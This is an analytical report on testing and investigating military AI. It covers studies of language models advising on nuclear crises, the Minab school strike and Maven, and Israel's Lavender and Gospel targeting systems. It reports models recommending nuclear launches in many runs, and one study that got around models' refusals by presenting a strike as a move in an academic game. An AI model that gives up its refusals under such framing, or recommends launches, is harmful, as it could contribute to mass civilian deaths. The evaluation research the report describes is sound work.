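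The models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows considerable randomness, so a stricter one would presumably make the answers more consistent. However, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't prove restraint. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31%) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

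In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same scenarios in different languages. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against a country without them. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation. When the country was already winning without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, which was evidently enough to get around the refusals.

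GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with these results:

| Study | What the model had to do | Use of nuclear weapons by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options in a short crisis scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a long crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch is sure to win | 93–100% of runs |

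These percentages are in different units, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. Readers can't take any of them as the rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander. The failure-rate calculation for weapons assumed trials that resemble operations, and these tests don't resemble them.

Such tests are still useful for finding out what a model can do. If it picks a hospital as a target even once, its supplier can no longer claim that it never would. Testers can also compare models under identical conditions, as Drinkall did, and look for circumstances that change a model's behaviour. Deadlines seem an obvious one to test, because commanders usually have them. But the findings go out of date quickly. The three nuclear studies appeared within about six months of each other and tested three different versions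 of Claude Sonnet.

### What a model's explanation is worth

An investigator can ask a model why it recommended a target, but the model generates its explanation as it does all its text, by predicting likely words, so a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose an option called "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". A busy reader of that description might not realise which option the model had chosen.

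Touchent found that the wording of an explanation can predict the decision. Claude Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 13 of the 30 English runs in which the country was already winning. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. This doesn't show that moral reasoning prevented launches, because the model generated the reasons and the decision together.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all the analysis in English, the launch rate in the same scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When the model was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37%. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, however, models broke the law less often if they reasoned step by step first. An armed force that requires written reasons from its software should therefore test the software with that requirement in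 place, because it may behave differently without it.

The legal justifications that Claude reportedly drafted inside Maven are weak evidence for the same reason. Running the same case again with one fact changed would be a better check. If the model wrote that it recommended a building as a target because no civilians were there, an auditor could add a clinic to the file and see whether the recommendation changes. The auditor would need the exact model version, its instructions and all the data it received.

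### Whether civilian tests carry over

One reason for hope is that outside specialists already examine the same models for civilian use, and their access has improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

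How far findings from tests of a public model apply to a military version depends on what the two versions share. Unfavourable results probably carry over better than favourable ones. If both versions rest on the same trained model, a weakness in that model is likely to be present in both unless someone shows otherwise. Drinkall similarly justifies testing public models on the grounds that developers find it hard to remove harmful associations by retraining.

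A reassuring test result may depend on guardrails or instructions that differ in the government's version of the model. The experiments above suggest that a small change can alter the outcome, since one added instruction more than doubled Claude's launch rate. Jensen and colleagues recommend separate, independent testing of any model that an organisation has set up with its own instructions, documents and tools.

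Civilian evaluations may not test the abilities that matter in military use. An evaluator looking for signs that a model deceives its developers may never test whether it can distinguish a barracks from a clinic, and may lack the security clearance to use realistic data. Civilian evaluations can therefore justify rejecting some models early, but not skipping military tests.

The Pentagon seems to agree that it needs its own tests. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit invited companies to propose benchmarks and a testing system that work with any supplier's model, at classification levels up to top secret. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the system should also measure whether people and AI working together do better than either alone. None of the studies described so far measured this, although in most planned military uses a person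 reads the model's answer before anyone acts on it.

### The person who checks the answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports what it calls the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, each of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. For most aircraft, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, drawn from an identical survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

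Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right, which lowers both rates. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

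They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This seems doubtful. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The 45% probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

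Distrust of automated systems can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The cadets' training may explain their results, since West Point teaches them about both AI and military decisions, but the study didn't assign training at random and the groups differed in other ways. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while civilians scored 52%, barely better than chance. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for everything that leads a person to apply to West Point. To isolate the effect of a course, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group and test everyone afterwards.

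A short course on AI could make people more likely to over-rely on it. In the original survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot. The Army's planned eight-hour course for Maven operators might leave some of them knowing just enough to rely on AI too much, so it would be worth testing them before and after.

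Test reports affect how far people trust a system. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the testing was good, but if it was poor, an official assurance that a system has passed could make well-trained officers less careful.

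People may check a system less as it gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from over-relying on software when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct detections in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. Interfaces that make people verify a recommendation independently seem to help most, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

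The experiment's conditions were very different from those in a targeting cell. The cadets were rested, nobody's life depended on their answers, and the advice was a single word rather than a page of confident prose. A later section covers what investigators have learned about overreliance at Central Command. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the secretary of defense to assess how AI affects soldiers' effectiveness, skills and readiness.

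### The assessment team that Congress ordered

Congress has already required the Pentagon to assess its AI models. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the department must set up a team from across its services and commands to write a common method of assessment. The act sets four deadlines:

- **1 June 2026:** establish the team.
- **1 January 2027:** name the organisations responsible for AI in each field.
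- **1 June 2027:** finish the method, including standards for performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics.
- **1 January 2028:** assess every major AI system with it.

The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. It is not publicly clear whether it met the first deadline. Even if it meets the last deadline, GenAI.mil will have been in use for two years by then.

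The method must specify how models will be revalidated over time, which could help with findings that go out of date. But the act leaves the hardest choices to the department. The law firm WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the act does not call for a list of prohibited and high-risk uses, which an earlier framework under President Biden included. The act also doesn't require anyone outside the government to take part in the assessments.

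The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team. That officer's office runs GenAI.mil, oversees Maven and has filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division. In January 2026 Hegseth told the office to define measures of how fast it deploys AI. According to a War Department news release, he also listed testing and evaluation among the areas where he was "blowing up" barriers, and gave a separate team the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The separate team can't waive the assessments themselves, because a statute requires them, but it could presumably waive testing rules that the department writes to carry them out.

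The definition of a "major" system may cause more trouble. It covers deployed systems that have at least 500 users a year and are tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven and GenAI.mil should qualify, but a specialised targeting tool for a cell of 20 people would not, however many strikes they plan with it. The department could still choose to assess such a tool, but this section of the act doesn't require it to.

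## Reconstructing the Minab school strike

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just started sending pupils home because of the war, and parents had about half an hour at most to collect them. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 am and the second less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

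Other totals still circulate. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier official toll of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The lower figure is probably close to the truth, because Airwars found independent sources for nearly all of the prosecutor's names. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, although many news stories describe it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

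The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, saying only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. However, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded by 11 March that a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school, as Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The building was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The missiles therefore apparently did not go astray, but it remains to be explained how a school got onto the list.

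### An old label on a new school

In 2013 the school and the naval base shared one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed that the school had its own entrance and a fence separating it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The new walls and entrances appear to have been complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

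The fullest account of the error is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, say US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. These later reviews are more troubling than the lost remark, because the missing connection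 between the two systems does not explain why several other people missed a playground.

Bloomberg also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the walls and playground were already visible from space, so looking at them would have been enough to raise doubts about the label. According to CNN's sources, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Both reports can be true if the label dated from before the walls were built and the images from after.

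The official database, MIDB, dates back to the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. GAO wrote in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of sites that forces must not attack. An outdated entry can therefore both put a school on the target list and leave it off the no-strike list.

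Correcting such a database is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

### The rush to a thousand targets

After talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, planners had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

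Analysts could not refresh every record in time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, says they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for finding enemy targets that move, such as missile launchers, but a building's use can change before its record is updated, and civilians are most at risk when that happens.

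CNN's three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old information. Senior commanders approved some strikes despite these alerts. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven, the targeting platform, along with other possible targets. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

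Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. If both accounts are accurate, some of Maven's users believed that the software was performing a check that the contracts did not include.

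People reviewed the site after Maven recommended it. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high at every stage. Under military doctrine, commanders can also use an optional step called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and disagreements over what a target is. A former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. Bloomberg reported that Central Command vetted targets before the war. If the school was among them, investigators would want to know whether the reviewers could see the 2019 remark.

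### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon once had other staff who might have caught the error. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent and assess civilian harm, and about 200 people eventually worked on this. Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several of them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Former staff told ProPublica that the command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

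No one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Officials attributed the omission partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so more staff alone might not have helped.

Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A review probably had a better chance of doing so than the other checks, because the specialists map the civilians around a target and look for lower-risk ways to strike it, so they would have had reason to look for schools. The other reviewers were mostly confirming a military label.

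### How the explanation changed

In the first days after the strike, many critics suspected that AI was involved. Reports had linked Anthropic's Claude to the US capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. (A later section covers Anthropic's statements on Claude's role.) On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target.

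Six days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the opposite explanation. In it, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the base was a deliberate target, the kind planners choose long in advance, whereas the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

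The September investigation partly supports both explanations. Its sources agree that people had kept a wrong record, but add that the software sped up the work and that some staff trusted it too much. Albergotti's conclusion that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" now looks premature.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Satellite images and the school's website show what the site was, and families, morgues and Airwars's researchers have established who died there. US responsibility is also close to certain, although the US has not officially admitted it. The claim about the outdated record rests on unnamed officials, but several news organisations reported it separately and it fits the images. President Trump has said that nobody will ever be able to say what happened, but in July he accepted that old intelligence was a possible cause.

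The claim of overreliance on Maven is much less certain. It comes from one news organisation's sources, who could not share everything they knew. Officials who helped to investigate the strike may know the facts well, but they may also resent the delay or the staffing cuts. Palantir has an obvious interest in the opposite conclusion. The report of bypassed alerts comes from CNN's three sources, and outsiders can't tell whether any of them also spoke to Bloomberg.

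### The official inquiries

On 13 March Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", as Fox News reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026).

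The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, and the command has held it since. This weakens the investigator's independence, because the command chose and struck the target, ordered the inquiry, and now controls the result.

Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages. The first two had indicated within a week that US forces hit the school. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this by early July. A US official replied that the Pentagon intended the independent investigation to replace the third stage. This is reasonable, because DIA supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work. But Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once.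 They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews, so officers who were still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from it.

Members of Congress have tried several ways of getting the report:

- In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, as ABC News reported in *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
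- In July Senator Tim Kaine asked what procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target, and for anyone to review the target afterwards (Kaine, 2026).
- In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th of that month.

Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December, there was still no public sign of it.

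The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so it could put off the deadline by not declaring the report complete, which would be harder to do if the bill set a fixed date.

The Army did finish a long inquiry into another attack in the same war, an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, a day after the Minab strike. By mid-November officers were briefing the families on a report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. That report isn't public either, and several relatives found it inadequate, but the families have at least been able to question someone about it.

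### What the UN mission concluded

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, US forces aimed at the school building without doing everything feasible to verify the target, and they acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in *UN Report*, Anzalone 2026). The mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes.

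"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding of recklessness is the most contestable part, because it depends on what commanders knew. The mission said they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. The best public evidence for that is CNN's report of the alerts, but a commander alerted that a record is old would not know from that alone that the building is a school. If hundreds of targets had the same alert, commanders knew that some of their information was probably wrong without knowing which part. Whether ignoring that is reckless or merely negligent is a legal question, and a court would want to see the alerts.

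According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the other accounts do not mention. If so, the planners had a specific and perhaps recent reason to strike, as well as the old label, and the investigation would have to trace a second piece of intelligence. The Pentagon's report could settle this.

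### The records an investigator needs

An investigator who wanted to reconstruct the decision, and not only the explosion, would need the records below. Very few of them are public.

| Record | What it would show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of each data item | Where the wrong label came from and who last confirmed it | Partly known, from unnamed officials; the database entry itself is secret |
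| Version of the software and of each model | What Maven could and could not do on that day | Nothing |
| What the screen displayed | Whether users saw the age of the data or any alert | Nothing definite; the press accounts leave it open |
| Who approved the target, and how long they looked | Whether the review was real or a formality | The types of staff normally involved, but no names or times |
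| Which check would have stopped the strike | What to fix first | Several candidates; no published test of any of them |

Each data item needs its own date. An entry that an analyst "reviewed" in 2023 looks current, even if its label dates from 2012 and its photograph from 2019. Both the investigator and the officer who approves the strike should be able to see all three dates.

An investigator would need a preserved copy of the February version of Maven, together with the data it held then, because Palantir has changed the system since the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This welcome change suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it does not show that Palantir had promised one before.

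A record of the screen would help to reconcile the two main press accounts. CNN's sources say the targeting system warned users about old records, while Bloomberg's say that some staff were counting on Maven to do so. The alerts may have appeared in the database but not on Maven's map, which would be a design fault. Commanders may have seen them while junior staff did not, which would be a failure of communication. Or alerts may have been so common that people stopped reading them, which would be a predictable result of letting the database go out of date.

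Officers who approved hundreds of targets in a few days cannot be expected to recall, months later, how long they spent on one of them, but software can easily log those times. A log would also show whether anyone opened the satellite image, while interviews can establish what the officers believed about Maven.

To find out what would have stopped the strike, investigators could restore the February system, attach the analyst's remark to the entry and see whether Maven still recommended the site. They could also give the file to experienced reviewers who don't know the case, half with a recent photograph and half with the old one. New images should be the priority if most reviewers with the recent photograph notice the playground and most of the others don't, but they won't solve much if neither group notices it.

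### Ten errors in a thousand targets

Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date in a way that matters. A list of 1,000 targets from that database would then contain about 10 such errors, even if every algorithm worked as designed. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The real rate isn't public. Old information is often still correct (a runway recorded in 2012 is usually still a runway), and many outdated entries would send a missile to an empty warehouse rather than a school. But given how old much of the intelligence reportedly was, an estimate of 1% does not seem especially pessimistic.

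Reviewers should catch some of the errors. If five people check each target and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing a wrong entry, all five miss it with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%. The expected number of surviving errors falls from ten to 0.003. But if all five read the same record and look at the same old image, they will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, they catch no more than one reviewer would, and on average two of the ten errors survive. The high confidence at every stage in Minab suggests that the reviews there were closer to this case than to five independent checks.

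A single check with separate information would therefore help more than several extra signatures. Suppose an analyst spends half an hour on each target, comparing a recent commercial image with the old one and searching public maps for schools and hospitals. For 1,000 targets this takes 500 hours, or two 12-hour days for 21 analysts. The North Korean experience shows that a full update takes far longer, but this check would only need to flag doubtful targets, which commanders could then postpone. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer vision to compare images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike.

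Software that speeds up targeting can also increase the number of errors without changing the error rate. If 1% of targets are wrong, a command that prepares 1,000 targets in the time it once needed for 100 can expect ten errors instead of one. To keep the expected number at one, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%, through a more accurate database or better checks.

### Whether "did the AI do it?" is the right question

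The House Democrats' first question, whether AI identified the school as a target, is ambiguous. The Pentagon could truthfully answer "no", because people gave the site its military label years before the war, or "yes", because Maven recommended the site for the first day. Their second question, whether a human verified the target, is similarly ambiguous, because several people apparently reviewed it but were confident in a wrong conclusion.

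David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, and no major account claims otherwise. But the software could still have influenced that decision.

People argue about the question partly because they want to know whom to blame. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said in March that a commander will ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer", Military Times reported. This is a sound rule of responsibility, and the law of war supports it, but it is less useful as a method of investigation. Investigators who follow it could stop at the commander without asking why the screen showed what it did.

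A more useful question is who had the job of noticing that the record was old, and what they could see. The analyst noticed but had no working way to change the database. DIA maintained the database but had not corrected it. The commanders reportedly had alerts and set them aside. Palantir says finding bad intelligence was never its task. The civilian-harm team might have noticed, but nobody asked it to look. Investigators can check most of this from contracts, job descriptions and database logs, without explaining how any model works.

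## Israel's target-selection systems and Microsoft's inquiry into its own cloud

In November 2023 an Israeli air strike hit a car in southern Lebanon, killing three girls aged 10 to 14 and their grandmother. The Israeli military denied using AI during the strike but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target, according to *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation reprinted in the Irish Examiner. An Israeli intelligence officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a house and that people had then decided to strike. If so, the denial could be true even though AI contributed to the deaths.

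An intelligence system influences a strike by directing analysts to certain people and buildings and supplying much of what they read about them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) classes Israel's tools as data-processing systems rather than autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides on each attack. The tools would probably fall outside US Directive 3000.09, as Maven does.

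Translation services can affect who is killed. One intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by incorrect machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target.

### How Lavender and the Gospel work

Lavender scores people in Gaza from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, according to an officer who spoke to AP. Signs that could raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appearing in Hamas files, and often changing address or phone number, according to a late 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. The last of these seems a poor sign in wartime, because families who flee their homes do the same.

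Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its evidence is a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Engineers start with people the military already suspects and treat everyone else as unlabelled. An algorithm identifies features common among the suspects, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspects. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

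This method suits problems where engineers have examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of the opposite. They can't directly count false alarms, because nobody has established which of the unlabelled people are civilians.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) gives a different description, in which people define the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds whoever fits. An auditor could read such a definition and object to it, but would have to test a learned model on known cases.

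The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets. According to the Post, it draws on hundreds of algorithms that process intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and it produces coordinates for an analyst to vet. A senior officer then adds the approved ones to a "target bank". One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, cutting a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst can check such a result by looking at the photograph.

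A proposal to hit the family home of a suspected militant, another category that Human Rights Watch lists, is harder to check. The system may locate the building correctly, but the case for attacking it depends on whether a person has been correctly labelled a militant. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a location such as the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, and warns that phone location is too imprecise to prove that a particular person is there.

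Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel generated 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the military announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 people

The best-known figures come from an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. It drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians*. One said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, according to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender*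 (2024).

Officers also knew that Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. The EPIS Think Tank reports that the military adopted Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, after checking a random sample. The 10% figure presumably comes from that check. All of these numbers come from the testimony of anonymous officers, and outsiders have no copy of the list or the sample.

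If the figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and its attacks also killed relatives and neighbours of people who were on it. The error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If officers checked 300 names and found 30 errors, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people.

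A 10% error rate on the list is compatible with a very low rate of false alarms in the population. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that Gaza has 500,000 men of fighting age and that 40,000 of them belong to armed groups. The results would depend heavily on the score that officers chose as the threshold:

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members marked | 33,300 of 40,000 | 38,000 of 40,000 |
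| Non-members marked | 3,700 of 460,000 (0.8%) | 13,800 of 460,000 (3%) |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 10% | 27% |

With the strict threshold, the developers could truthfully report that the system cleared more than 99% of non-members. Loosening the threshold finds 4,700 more members but wrongly marks 10,100 more people. Elliott cites the officers' claim that Unit 8200 widened the search during the first weeks of the war. If the military had measured the 10% before such a change, the figure would no longer describe the list in use.

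At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking that a target is male could catch hardly any of the errors, because any man marked by mistake would pass. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military reportedly considered the 10% error rate tolerable, and there was no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

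### Why "error" is hard to define

Counting errors requires knowing who was really a militant. The officers who checked the sample presumably relied on intelligence files, and some of the same material probably went into the software's scores. Their 10% would then measure how often an analyst disagreed with the software after reading similar evidence. If a captured document wrongly listed someone as a fighter, the software might flag that person and the officers might count the identification as correct. AP's source said that in one case the system misidentified a list of high-school students as potential militants. Someone noticed that mistake, but many more could have gone unnoticed.

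The checkers also need to agree on what counts as an error. Israeli military procedure allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a file might correctly link a clerk to Hamas even though the clerk is not a lawful target. One checker could mark that entry as correct while another marks it as an error.

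A person's status can change too. A soldier told the Post that the military used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed those people were still active militants. Another soldier told AP that AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere. An attack based on the correct person, status and address can still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

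After a strike, investigators would need to interview families and check local records to establish who the dead were. Without that work, a mistaken label may never be corrected and could even carry over into later versions of the system. If staff recorded everyone on the list who was killed as a militant, and engineers trained the next version on those records, the measured error rate might fall while the real one rose. There is no public evidence that this happened, but an auditor should check for it.

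An auditor could run a better test by including people whom investigators had independently confirmed as civilians, such as long-serving hospital staff, without telling the reviewers which names were theirs. These people would provide some of the confirmed negatives that the learning method lacks. Hospital staff are not typical of the population, so the test wouldn't produce an exact error rate, but it could show whether the human check works.

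### The military's answer and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, calls both claims "completely false" (IDF, 2024). It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of harm to civilians.

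Much of this is compatible with what the six officers said. They said that people approved the software's suggestions with very little checking, not that it launched attacks by itself. The IDF describes what its procedures require, whereas the officers' accounts concern what they say happened in the first weeks of a war. The IDF gives no error rate or minimum review time, and Elliott noted in 2024 that it had not explicitly denied the claim of 20-second reviews. Logs showing how long each file was open would help to settle how much checking took place, as they would for the Minab strike.

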